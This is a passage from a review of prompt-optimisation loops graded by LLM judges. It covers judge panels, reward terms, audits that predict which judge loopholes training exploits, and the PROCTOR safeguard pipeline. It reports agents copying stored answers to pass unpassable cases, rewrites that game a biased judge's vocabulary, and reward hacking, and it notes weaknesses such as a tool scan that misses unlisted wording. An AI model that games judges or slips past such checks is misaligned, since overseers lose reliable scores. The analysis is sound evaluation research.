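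The rewriter also has to turn feedback on every criterion into a single revision. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, studied how well this works by optimising the prompt of an LLM judge. The judge, Qwen3-8B, rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency, and its prompt had a separate instruction for each. They measured success by the Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and those of human experts, which is 1 when both rank the summaries identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

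The optimiser extended TextGrad, so it used separate model calls to criticise the judge's errors, suggest edits and rewrite the instructions. Darshan and Divekar varied which of these steps handled the criteria one at a time and which handled all four together. For comparison, they gave each criterion its own prompt and optimisation run.

Merging the feedback made it vaguer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated from 1 to 10 how closely the suggested edits focused on a single criterion. The ratings averaged 9.0 when the second step handled one criterion at a time and 3.7 when it handled all four at once. The rewriter followed vague suggestions about as faithfully as focused ones.

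With separate prompts, the average correlation rose from 0.274 to 0.305. With a shared prompt, it never rose by more than 0.012, and in six of the eight settings no revision beat the starting instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5".

Vague feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the shared prompt that gained 0.012 came from the setting that merged the criteria at every step, and most settings with focused feedback gained nothing. Darshan and Divekar found a second problem when they combined the best instruction for each of the four criteria, taken from the separate runs, into one prompt. The correlation fell to 0.220, below the starting prompt's 0.284. They had chosen the instructions by their test set results, which should have favoured the combination.

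They suspect that the long instructions drew the judge's attention away from the short ones. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction still had about four. That is plausible, but they didn't test instructions of equal length.

Both problems looked smaller in a rerun with stronger models from the DeepSeek v4 family. Merging the criteria still made the feedback vaguer, but every shared prompt improved, finishing between 0.409 and 0.429. The separate prompts gained more, but they started much lower and finished at 0.403. Two settings that differed only in whether the second step merged the criteria both gained 0.039.

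With three runs per setting, small differences could be noise. The experiment gives a good reason to collect feedback on each criterion separately and to test the combined prompt, but it doesn't show that merged feedback always reduces accuracy.

### A better judge

Wahi tried to improve the code-quality suite's judge, which was too generous. In one case, a software library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge rated it 4 out of 5 and described the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

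Wahi tested six versions of the judge's prompt on the 54 code directories. The table shows how many ratings exactly matched the reference (worked out from Wahi's percentages) and the ratings' average distance from it.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
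| 3 | Capped ratings for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning steps to verify findings | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Capped ratings for interface code that never closes its subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Put the rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric did not improve exact agreement. The sixth round changed only the order of the judge's output. A language model writes from left to right, so the score can depend on the rationale only if the rationale comes first. Wahi concludes that constraining what the judge can do works better than advising it on what to value.

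The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% is a difference of five directories, and the gain over the original prompt is only three. Each round ran once. Wahi also didn't test the new order with the original rubric, so the new order may have worked only in combination with the earlier changes.

Another weakness is that a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. If that model was also too generous, a stricter judge would have agreed less with the reference ratings but more with the ratings engineers would have given. That could partly explain why four rounds of attempts to make the judge stricter appeared to fail.

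Having the judge reason first also can't help when its reasoning contains the mistake. In Gozel's coding experiment, the judge explained what the faulty line of the interval program did and then praised it.

How a developer asks the judge to evaluate outputs can matter as much as the rubric. Savolainen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to evaluate summaries generated from prompts that a small Llama model had rewritten. After the rewriter was trained, the average score for news summaries fell from 3.79 to 3.44 out of 5. But when GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries in pairs, it preferred those from the trained rewriter's prompts 67% of the time.

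When comparing summaries in pairs, the judge also strongly favoured the second one. Summaries from a different trained rewriter beat those from the original prompt 18% of the time when they came first and 73% when they came second. Savolainen and colleagues shuffled the order, which cancels this bias on average. A loop that always put the new prompt's output second would accept many rewrites that improved nothing.

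### Several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges weakens an exploit that works on only one of them, but may not remove it. Suppose three judges each give an ordinary refund reply 3 points, and one of them adds a point for an apology. An apology raises the score by a full point when that judge is used alone, and by a third of a point when all three are averaged. The smaller gain is still enough for the loop to select for apologies.

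Penalising disagreement between judges can remove the apology's remaining advantage. One rule subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their average. The apologetic reply, with scores of 4, 3 and 3, then gets 3.33 − 0.47 = 2.86, below the ordinary reply's 3. But if all three judges reward apologies, the scores are 4, 4 and 4, so there is no disagreement to penalise and the apologetic reply keeps its full one-point advantage.

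The penalty can also reject a real improvement. If a reply solves a customer's problem in an unusual way and only one judge gives it credit, scores of 5, 3 and 3 become 2.72 after the penalty. Taking the lowest score instead means that an exploit has to fool every judge, but it also lets the strictest judge decide the result. Sound contract explanations would then have failed because one judge rejected them for lacking a standard phrase.

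How much a panel helps depends on how far its members make the same mistakes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average contains about as much information as this number of independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between judges, ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. Adding more judges never raises this number above five.

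Measurements of judge panels give similarly low numbers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its main panel of ten open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Using more than five judges brought almost no benefit, and no way of weighting the votes made the panel equivalent to three independent judges.

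A loop that counts every vote as separate evidence will therefore overestimate the strength of its evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested this with samples of 100 answer pairs. A test that treated all the votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one piece of evidence.

Both papers measured judges on existing answers. Optimising against a panel could make the judges' shared errors more important, because an exploit that fools every judge gets a higher reward than one that fools only one. A useful panel would therefore combine different kinds of evidence, such as a judge's score for tone and a lookup in the shop's order records for the refund decision.

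Wahi proposes a panel of four roles for the code-quality judge. An Examiner lists the facts without scoring them, an Advocate argues for a high score, a Challenger argues for a low one, and an Adjudicator decides. If the Challenger establishes that the code has a critical memory leak, the robustness rating can't exceed 2. Wahi hasn't tested the design and warns that debate may make a judge more confident without making it more accurate. If one model plays all four roles, they may also share its blind spots. Such caps might help if software enforced them, but caps written into the rubric had already failed in rounds 3 and 5.

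### Extra reward terms

A developer can also add a term to the reward that targets one known exploit. Two of the three studies, TAPR and SAGE, trained a rewriter and left the system that received its rewrites unchanged, so they apply directly to prompt rewriting. The third trained the target model itself, an image generator, so it applies only by analogy.

TAPR's reward has two equally weighted parts. One scores the target model's answer, and the other rates the rewritten prompt from 0 to 5 on how well it keeps the original meaning and follows common advice on prompt writing. Savolainen and colleagues average the scores from two judges to reduce bias.

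The second part should penalise semantic drift even when the answer scores well, but it doesn't rule drift out. In one training run on news articles, the rewriter turned an instruction to summarise the text into a request for a family-friendly joke, and the target model wrote jokes for every article.

On a set of factual questions, accuracy was 59.2% with the prompt-quality term and 57.2% without it. On GSM8K, it was 83.6% with the term and 82.8% without. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test items, so chance could explain both differences. The term had a clearer effect on training. Without it, the rewriter barely changed its prompts and ended up with lines such as "Answer the question".

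A prompt can now earn points for looking well written even if it doesn't help the target model. Savolainen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the rise in reward may come from satisfying the prompt-quality criteria. Their final evaluation also used GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges from training. Reusing that judge matters little for factual questions with reference answers, where they found one wrong verdict in 100, but it weakens the evidence on summaries.

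**A penalty for changing nothing.** In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rewrite search queries. The reward was NDCG@10, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the first ten results rank the relevant documents. On HotpotQA questions, the original queries scored 0.663, while the model's rewrites before training scored 0.637. Copying the query was therefore safe, and the rewriter often learned to do it.

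The paper calls this reward hacking, but it doesn't fit the wider definition well. Copying a good query produces good search results, so the reward is correct, but the rewriter stops trying other queries that might be better.

The first of two changes replaced an instruction to keep the query if no better one was available with an instruction to explore. The second added a small reward penalty for exact copies of the query, given as 0.05 in one place and 0.02 in another.

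| Set-up | Search score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep good queries | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Instruction to explore | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Instruction to explore, with penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new instruction accounted for nearly all of the effect. The penalty forced changes to most of the remaining queries, and the search score fell by 0.002. That drop may be noise, but forcing changes is still risky because some queries need no improvement. The rewriter can also easily avoid the penalty by changing one character. A similar penalty in a prompt optimiser would give the rewriter a reason to alter a prompt that already worked.

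SAGE also adjusts the reward according to the rewriting strategy that the model names, such as expanding a query or splitting it into smaller questions. It ranks the strategies by their average score in the batch and divides each reward by the rank. A rewrite that scores 0.9 under the second-ranked strategy receives 0.45, less than one that scores 0.5 under the first. This steers the model towards strategies that work. The search score on HotpotQA was 0.696 with this adjustment and 0.689 without it. But the formula doesn't check whether the model used the strategy it named, so the model could receive a higher reward by naming the top-ranked strategy even when it had used another.

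**A reward for realistic images.** The image experiments by Hong and colleagues show what an added reward term can do when all the existing rewards miss the same flaw. The researchers trained an image generator with the preference model HPS and a detector that checks for the requested objects. Using both gave steadier results than using either alone, but the pictures still contained visible distortions because neither reward detects such flaws well. The detector, for example, gave the flawed picture and the clean one the same score in 143 of the 202 test pairs.

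The new reward term, ArtifactReward, is the probability that an image-reading model gives to "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. It scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, compared with 133 for ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards.

When Hong and colleagues added this term to HPS and the detector, realism rose from 0.481 to 0.577 on a benchmark that GPT-4o scored, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.596 to 0.521. They consider the drop an expected trade-off because HPS had encouraged exaggerated colours.

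Hong and colleagues wrote the new judge's prompt with an automatic prompt optimiser, using about 200 labelled images. The prompt instructs the judge to ignore deliberate artistic styles and intentional surreal elements. That is sensible for ordinary pictures, but a generator trained to score well with this judge could learn to make its distortions look intentional. The optimised judge is still a proxy, so somebody has to test it on new images as the generator changes.

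### Auditing the judge before optimisation

A developer could also look for the judge's errors before starting the loop. Testing many worthless answers will usually reveal several that the judge accepts, but it won't show which of them an optimiser will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes a way to predict this for reinforcement learning.

Their prediction is based on "exposure", which is how often the starting model produces a certain kind of worthless answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, an answer type that makes up 4% of the output and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. A type that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that makes up only 0.3% of the output earns fewer than one. Training should therefore reinforce the first type sooner, even though the judge accepts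 the second at a higher rate.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on a small model that solved maths problems and whose only reward came from an LLM judge. They used 14 known types of answer that contain no solution but some judges accept. The model almost never produced these naturally (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first gave it a short round of training that included them at different rates.

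Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The type with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the type that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two types, chosen so that exposure and one of its two components predicted different types would come first. The type with the higher exposure came first in all six.

The judge's acceptance rate is still informative. On its own, it scored 0.937 at separating the types that the model exploited from those it didn't, compared with 0.974 for exposure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. General accuracy was a poor guide to whether a judge would be exploited. One judge was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the model in training exploited it in all three runs and the other judge in only one.

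Fixing the flaw with the highest exposure offers limited protection. When the researchers blocked the answer type that had won an earlier run, another type took over, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. In several runs, a type that the judge accepted more often also displaced the first winning type. An audit therefore has to continue after the first repair.

Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems. On these problems, a worthless answer that fooled the judge was often one of the few in its group to earn any reward, so training reinforced it strongly. On easy problems, many correct answers also earned reward, so training reinforced such an answer less.

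This study updated the weights of the model that wrote the answers, so it applies to prompt optimisation only by analogy. In the main runs, an exploit had to be rewarded between 234 and 804 times before learning accelerated. A prompt optimiser can adopt an exploit after a single good score, and one new instruction can make the target model always give a type of answer that it almost never gave before. The target model's starting behaviour may therefore predict much less in prompt optimisation.

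For prompts, a closer equivalent would be how often the rewriter proposes an instruction that triggers the judge's error. A developer could estimate this by generating a few hundred rewrites without selecting among them, running each on some test cases, and having people check a sample of the outputs that the judge passed. The developer could then fix the most frequent errors first. None of these studies tested this procedure, and it would miss instructions too rare to appear in the sample.

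## Limiting and checking the rewrites

An audit will miss some of the judge's errors, so developers can also limit what rewrites may change and test each one before keeping it. These safeguards work during the search, whereas prompt sanitisation cleans a prompt after optimisation has finished. The most detailed example is PROCTOR, which Wahi developed in response to the failures in the contract and code-quality loops. Its main principle is to reject any rewrite that fails a fixed check, even if a language model approves it.

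### One rewrite through PROCTOR

The contract preamble added the judge's preferred vocabulary to every explanation. Wahi doesn't trace the preamble step by step, but PROCTOR's published rules suggest how it would fare.

1. **Diagnosis.** A language model called the Critic reads the current prompt and the failing training cases with their verdicts. It explains the failures but may not write any prompt text, so that it can't invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it already favours. Here it would probably report that the explanations lack standard terms.
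2. **Writing.** The Optimizer, another language model, turns the diagnosis into a patch, which is a short list of edits. It has no tools, so it can't run tests, open files or apply the patch.
3. **Mechanical checks.** The Orchestrator, the only component with tools, runs four fixed checks on the patch. The preamble needs only one new instruction, adds no example, mentions no tools and leaves the output format alone, so it passes.
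4. **Review.** A third language model, the Teacher, grades the text of the patch. It considers whether the change will generalise, keeps the prompt's structure intact, is concise, and asks for something the target model can do. It might reject the preamble as padding or accept it as a house style.
5. **Application and re-evaluation.** The Orchestrator applies the patch and runs the training cases again. The judge favours the preamble, so the pass rate rises and the preamble stays.

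When a check or the Teacher rejects a patch, the Optimizer receives the reason and can revise the patch up to three times. If the pass rate falls after the Orchestrator applies a patch, the Critic diagnoses the newly failing cases and the Optimizer tries up to three times to repair the prompt. If every attempt fails, the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

In symbols, *S* is the current prompt, *p* is the patch and *S* ⊕ *p* is the patched prompt. *M*(*p*) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, *T*(*p*) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and *R* is the pass rate on the training cases. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

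*M*(*p*) ∧ *T*(*p*) = 1

and keeps it only if

*R*(*S* ⊕ *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*)

A patch must pass the mechanical checks and get the Teacher's approval, and then it must not lower the pass rate. If it fails a mechanical check, *M*(*p*) is 0 and the Teacher's approval makes no difference.

Because of this separation, no single component can both write and apply a bad change, but the last step still depends on the evaluator. Wahi calls re-evaluation "the ground truth for retention", yet in the contract suites an LLM judge supplies some or all of the marks behind *R*. The pass rates there depend on the judge's marks, even though comparing them is mechanical. PROCTOR therefore limits the Teacher's authority much more than the judge's.

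### What each limit controls

| Limit | Rule in PROCTOR | What it controls | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit cap | At most two instruction edits per patch, or five if the Critic calls for a restructuring | How many instructions change at once | One edit that replaces a large block of text |
| Example cap | At most one new example per patch | How fast training cases can enter the prompt | A rule that fits only one training case |
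| Fixed output format | The patched prompt must parse and declare the same output format | Crashes and unreadable answers | Wrong answers in the right format |
| Tool ban | No added text that tells the target model to read files, search, run commands or call outside services | Access to stored answers | The same request in wording the scan doesn't cover |

Examples are restricted further because copying a training case into the prompt is the easiest way to memorise it. The Optimizer must replace names, dates and identifiers with placeholders and invent a new case that shows the same pattern. It must also state the general principle, then show an action that breaks it and one that follows it. The Teacher looks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case, and for identifiers that occur in only one case. These rules address the kind of copying that Dropbox's engineers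 saw.

A ban on all specific details would exclude some good rules, because they contain exact figures. Suppose a patch tells the contract system to flag any term longer than 24 months. The rule will hold for new contracts if the figure comes from the company's contracting standard, but it may not if the Optimizer inferred the figure from three failing cases. The wording is identical either way, so Wahi lets the Teacher decide whether to accept such a rule. The Teacher can decide reliably only if it knows what the standard says.

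Code also can't easily check whether a rewrite preserves a prompt's meaning. It can confirm that the task definition hasn't changed, but an instruction elsewhere in the prompt can still change the task. The image experiments only instructed the rewriter to preserve the meaning of the request, and modern language models rarely changed it.

### Edit limits and behavioural limits

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi distinguishes limits on a prompt's text from limits on the behaviour it produces. The caps in PROCTOR are text limits, and a very small change can satisfy all of them and still do harm.

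For example, an optimiser might add this line to the refund assistant's prompt: "When the policy is unclear, give the customer the benefit of the doubt." This single edit adds no examples, doesn't mention tools, and keeps the output format the same. A reviewer might well approve it because it sounds like good customer service. But if the policy doesn't mention opened items, the assistant may refund all of them, and a judge that rewards clear decisions and a friendly tone would raise the score.

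The position of an instruction can also matter. Four cases timed out because Wahi's prompt told the agent to open a missing file. An instruction at the end of the section to skip such calls fixed only two of them. The Optimizer then moved nearly the same instruction above the original command and stated that it took priority, which fixed all four. The two versions would look similar to a reviewer, even though they had different results.

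Caps on each patch also don't limit the total change. Wahi's runs lasted about five iterations, so a prompt could gain ten instruction edits and five examples even with the normal caps. Wahi recommends tracking the prompt's total length and cumulative changes, and measuring its behaviour on a separate set of inputs.

A behavioural limit requires running the old and new prompts on the same inputs. The KL bound is hard to apply to hosted models, so it is more practical to limit how many cases a rewrite breaks. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small library of instructions that helps agents work with medical records. It tests each edit on up to 36 earlier cases, with up to 18 that had passed and up to 18 that had failed. It accepts the edit only if there is a net improvement and no more of the previously passing cases fail with the edit than in a re-run of the current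 library.

PROCTOR has no such condition on individual cases, so it would keep a rewrite that fixes five cases and breaks four.

GRASP's limit protects only the kinds of behaviour its test cases cover. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, GRASP raised average accuracy on one medical benchmark from 20.4% to 30.9%. On task types absent from training, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 67.0%, although the result varied widely between runs.

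### Held-out cases

PROCTOR also holds out some test cases before optimisation starts. It splits the suite once, keeping the same proportion of passes and failures in both parts. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher never receive the held-out cases. After each iteration, the Orchestrator records only the held-out pass rate, without reading which cases failed. If the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate doesn't, it records a warning about overfitting.

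The warning isn't part of the acceptance rule, so it doesn't block a patch. This keeps the held-out cases cleaner, because a loop that used them to choose prompts would gradually adapt to them. But somebody then has to act on the warning.

The largest test used the 100-case contract suite. Scores rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence and considers this the only result in the study that supports a claim about generalisation.

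But the held-out gain was only two cases. A gain of one case would have been 5.3 points, and a gain of three would have been 15.8. The result is evidence against severe overfitting but gives little information about the size of the real improvement.

The other suites provide even less evidence. PROCTOR skips the holdout when a suite has fewer than 20 cases, so none of the seven compliance suites has one. For suites with at least 20 cases, its written policy allows four to eight held-out cases, so the 19-case test must have used different settings. If a rewrite fixes one case in ten and breaks none, four held-out cases will show no change about 66% of the time. PROCTOR would then warn of overfitting even though the prompt had improved.

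PROCTOR's held-out cases also have the usual weakness, since the same judge marks them and would reward the contract preamble there too. Wahi's first paper suggests that a holdout can catch blatant cases of both memorisation and adaptation to the judge's phrasing. The later paper more accurately notes that new inputs can expose memorisation but miss a shortcut that works on the judge for every input.

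### Unpassable cases

Wahi calls an unpassable case a canary. Its reference answer is one that no honest analysis would produce, so a pass suggests that something is wrong with the test. The idea came from the faulty contract case about a full stop, which had exposed the copied answers.

PROCTOR deliberately includes unpassable test cases and requires a check for leaked answers before anyone trusts a perfect score on the suite. Checking whether an agent passed any unpassable case would be more sensitive, because an agent could copy the answer to one and still fail a different case, so its score would not be perfect and would not trigger the check.

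This safeguard can detect answer copying even if no one knows how the agent found the answers. It misses an agent that copies only some answers, and it does nothing about the preamble or the deleted tax rules, since neither depends on access to an answer key. It can also give false alarms if a badly written case turns out to be passable or a bug in the scoring software passes it.

Unpassable cases also need to stay out of the score that guides optimisation, as Wahi's later paper points out. Otherwise the Critic would keep receiving the full-stop case as a failure, and the Optimizer might eventually tell the agent to report full stops. The agent would then pass the case without any leak, but do worse on real contracts.

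### What PROCTOR caught

Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversions in roughly fifty iterations across ten suites.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the Orchestrator applied the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the target model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch contained too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the grading rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed an unpassable case by copying the answer | 1 |

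These events were uncommon in ordinary use. In the 100-case run, every check passed, the Teacher accepted the first draft, and the pass rate rose.

The six reversions are the best evidence that re-evaluation is necessary. All six patches had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review, but the pass rate fell after each one. The largest drop was from 88.9% to 33.3%, or five cases if this was the nine-case suite. Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance rather than a harmful patch, since each pass rate comes from a single run and PROCTOR reverts a patch after any drop.

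The other seven events are weaker evidence. In both example-cap rejections, the Optimizer had followed its own instructions, which allowed three examples, but the mechanical check allowed only one. A human audit may have caught the placeholder, and the accidental full-stop case revealed the copied answer. The three tool requests are therefore the clearest successes for the mechanical checks. The table contains no rejections by the edit cap and doesn't count the Teacher's, so it can't show how much either contributed.

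Wahi acknowledges several remaining problems. The Teacher is an LLM judge, and it grades text written to persuade it. During retries, the Optimizer has access to the Teacher's earlier objections, so a patch accepted on the third attempt may only be better at getting the Teacher's approval. The tool scan detects only the phrases on its list.

Some of the main judge's errors also can't be fixed mechanically. In one case, an agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. The judge also tends to fail sound explanations because of their wording. The preamble exploited this flaw, and Wahi lists it as unsolved.

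### Removing safeguards one at a time

Researchers can test whether a safeguard works by running the same system without it. Wahi describes the separate roles, caps, tool scan, Teacher, held-out sets and unpassable cases, but doesn't report matched runs without them. Wahi's closest comparison is between the runs with and without access to stored answers.

Other groups have run such tests on optimisers that edit "skills", reusable instructions that an agent reads before starting a task. SkillOpt limits the number of edits at each step, whereas GEPA can rewrite text freely (*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026). In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) removed the limit, and scores fell on all three benchmarks they tested.

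| Edit limit per step | Search questions | Spreadsheet tasks | Maths questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (default) | 87.1% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| None | 84.6% | 75.7% | 57.3% |
| 4 (separate comparison of limits) | 86.5% | 78.2% | 56.5% |
| 16 (separate comparison of limits) | 86.8% | 78.2% | 65.3% |

The drops are small, and the two results for a limit of four differ by 4.8 points on the maths questions, more than the apparent drop from removing the limit. A limit of 16 did at least as well as a limit of four in the same comparison. The results therefore give modest support for having some limit but no reason to prefer a very strict one. SkillOpt also accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a separate validation set, but the comparison doesn't include a run without that check.

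Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version of the gate. Their system, SAGE, is unrelated to the query rewriter of the same name. They kept SkillOpt's method of proposing edits and changed only the rule for accepting them. The new rule limits the share of cases an edit may break and requires the edit to fix more cases than it breaks, by a larger margin than chance would explain. Developers can also give broken cases more weight than fixed ones.

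With the model DeepSeek-V4, edits accepted by the original gate broke 36.5% of the maths questions that the skill had already solved. Edits accepted by the stricter gate broke none, and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the stricter gate raised the average score by 8.73 points, of which comparing individual cases contributed 6.20 and the test for chance 2.53. The higher scores are better evidence for the stricter gate than the absence of broken questions, because a gate that rejected every edit would also break nothing, and the paper doesn't report how many edits each gate accepted.

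Tests of related systems also support checking behaviour before accepting a change. In Moll and colleagues' experiments, skills written without validation worked no better than no skills. When they added their gate to five other methods, all five improved on familiar tasks, but none improved on unfamiliar ones. In *Skill-V* (2026), valid structure alone did not ensure that a revised skill stayed reliable, and enforcing all the acceptance conditions raised task success from 75.0% to 95.3%. *MultiEvoSkill* (2026) combines checks on structure and behaviour, and removing any one of them lowered scores by 1.46 to 14.74 points. Some optimisers still omit the behavioural check. Trace2Skill, for example, saves any revised document that isn't empty without testing its performance, according to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026).

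Rollback works less well when the harm goes unnoticed for several rounds. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, let an agent keep adding skills without checking them, and its performance eventually fell. Removing the harmful skills recovered only 17% of the loss. They attribute this to later skills, which the system wrote with the harmful ones in view. PROCTOR avoids the problem when a bad patch lowers the pass rate immediately. But a bad patch that the judge rates highly could stay for many rounds, and restoring the earlier prompt would also discard every useful edit made since.

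The experiments with SkillOpt, SAGE, GRASP and Shang and colleagues' system show that these gates can reduce losses from bad edits and lucky scores. The experiments scored results with answer keys or automatic checkers, so they didn't test whether the gates stop a rewrite that exploits a biased judge.

### The cost of limits

Running the tests takes most of the compute used for checking. In one iteration on Wahi's 100-case suite, diagnosing, writing and reviewing the patch used about 15,000 tokens, while evaluation used about 45 million. An extra text check therefore adds almost no tokens compared with an extra behavioural test. GRASP makes about 3.7 times as many model calls during training as the simplest methods in its comparison, mostly to test proposed edits.

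Strict tests also reject useful changes, especially in small suites. Under a version of SAGE's test that weighs fixed and broken cases equally, five fixes and three breakages could easily be luck, since a fair coin gives five or more heads in eight tosses 36% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, a rewrite needs at least five fixes even if it breaks nothing. In one of Wahi's suites, 12 of the 17 cases already passed, so a rewrite would have to fix all five failures without breaking anything. In the nine-case suite, where eight cases already passed, no rewrite could qualify.

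How to handle ties is a similar choice. PROCTOR keeps a patch that leaves the pass rate unchanged, so it can simplify a prompt but can also delete a rule that no test case covers. SkillOpt rejects ties, which protects such rules but also blocks new ones that would help only with cases missing from the test suite.

A fixed output format can block useful changes too. Accuracy fell when Han and Kim's in-loop gate enforced the JSON format. Wahi's most successful change to the code-quality judge put the rationale before the score, and a format check would have allowed this only if it accepted the same fields in any order.
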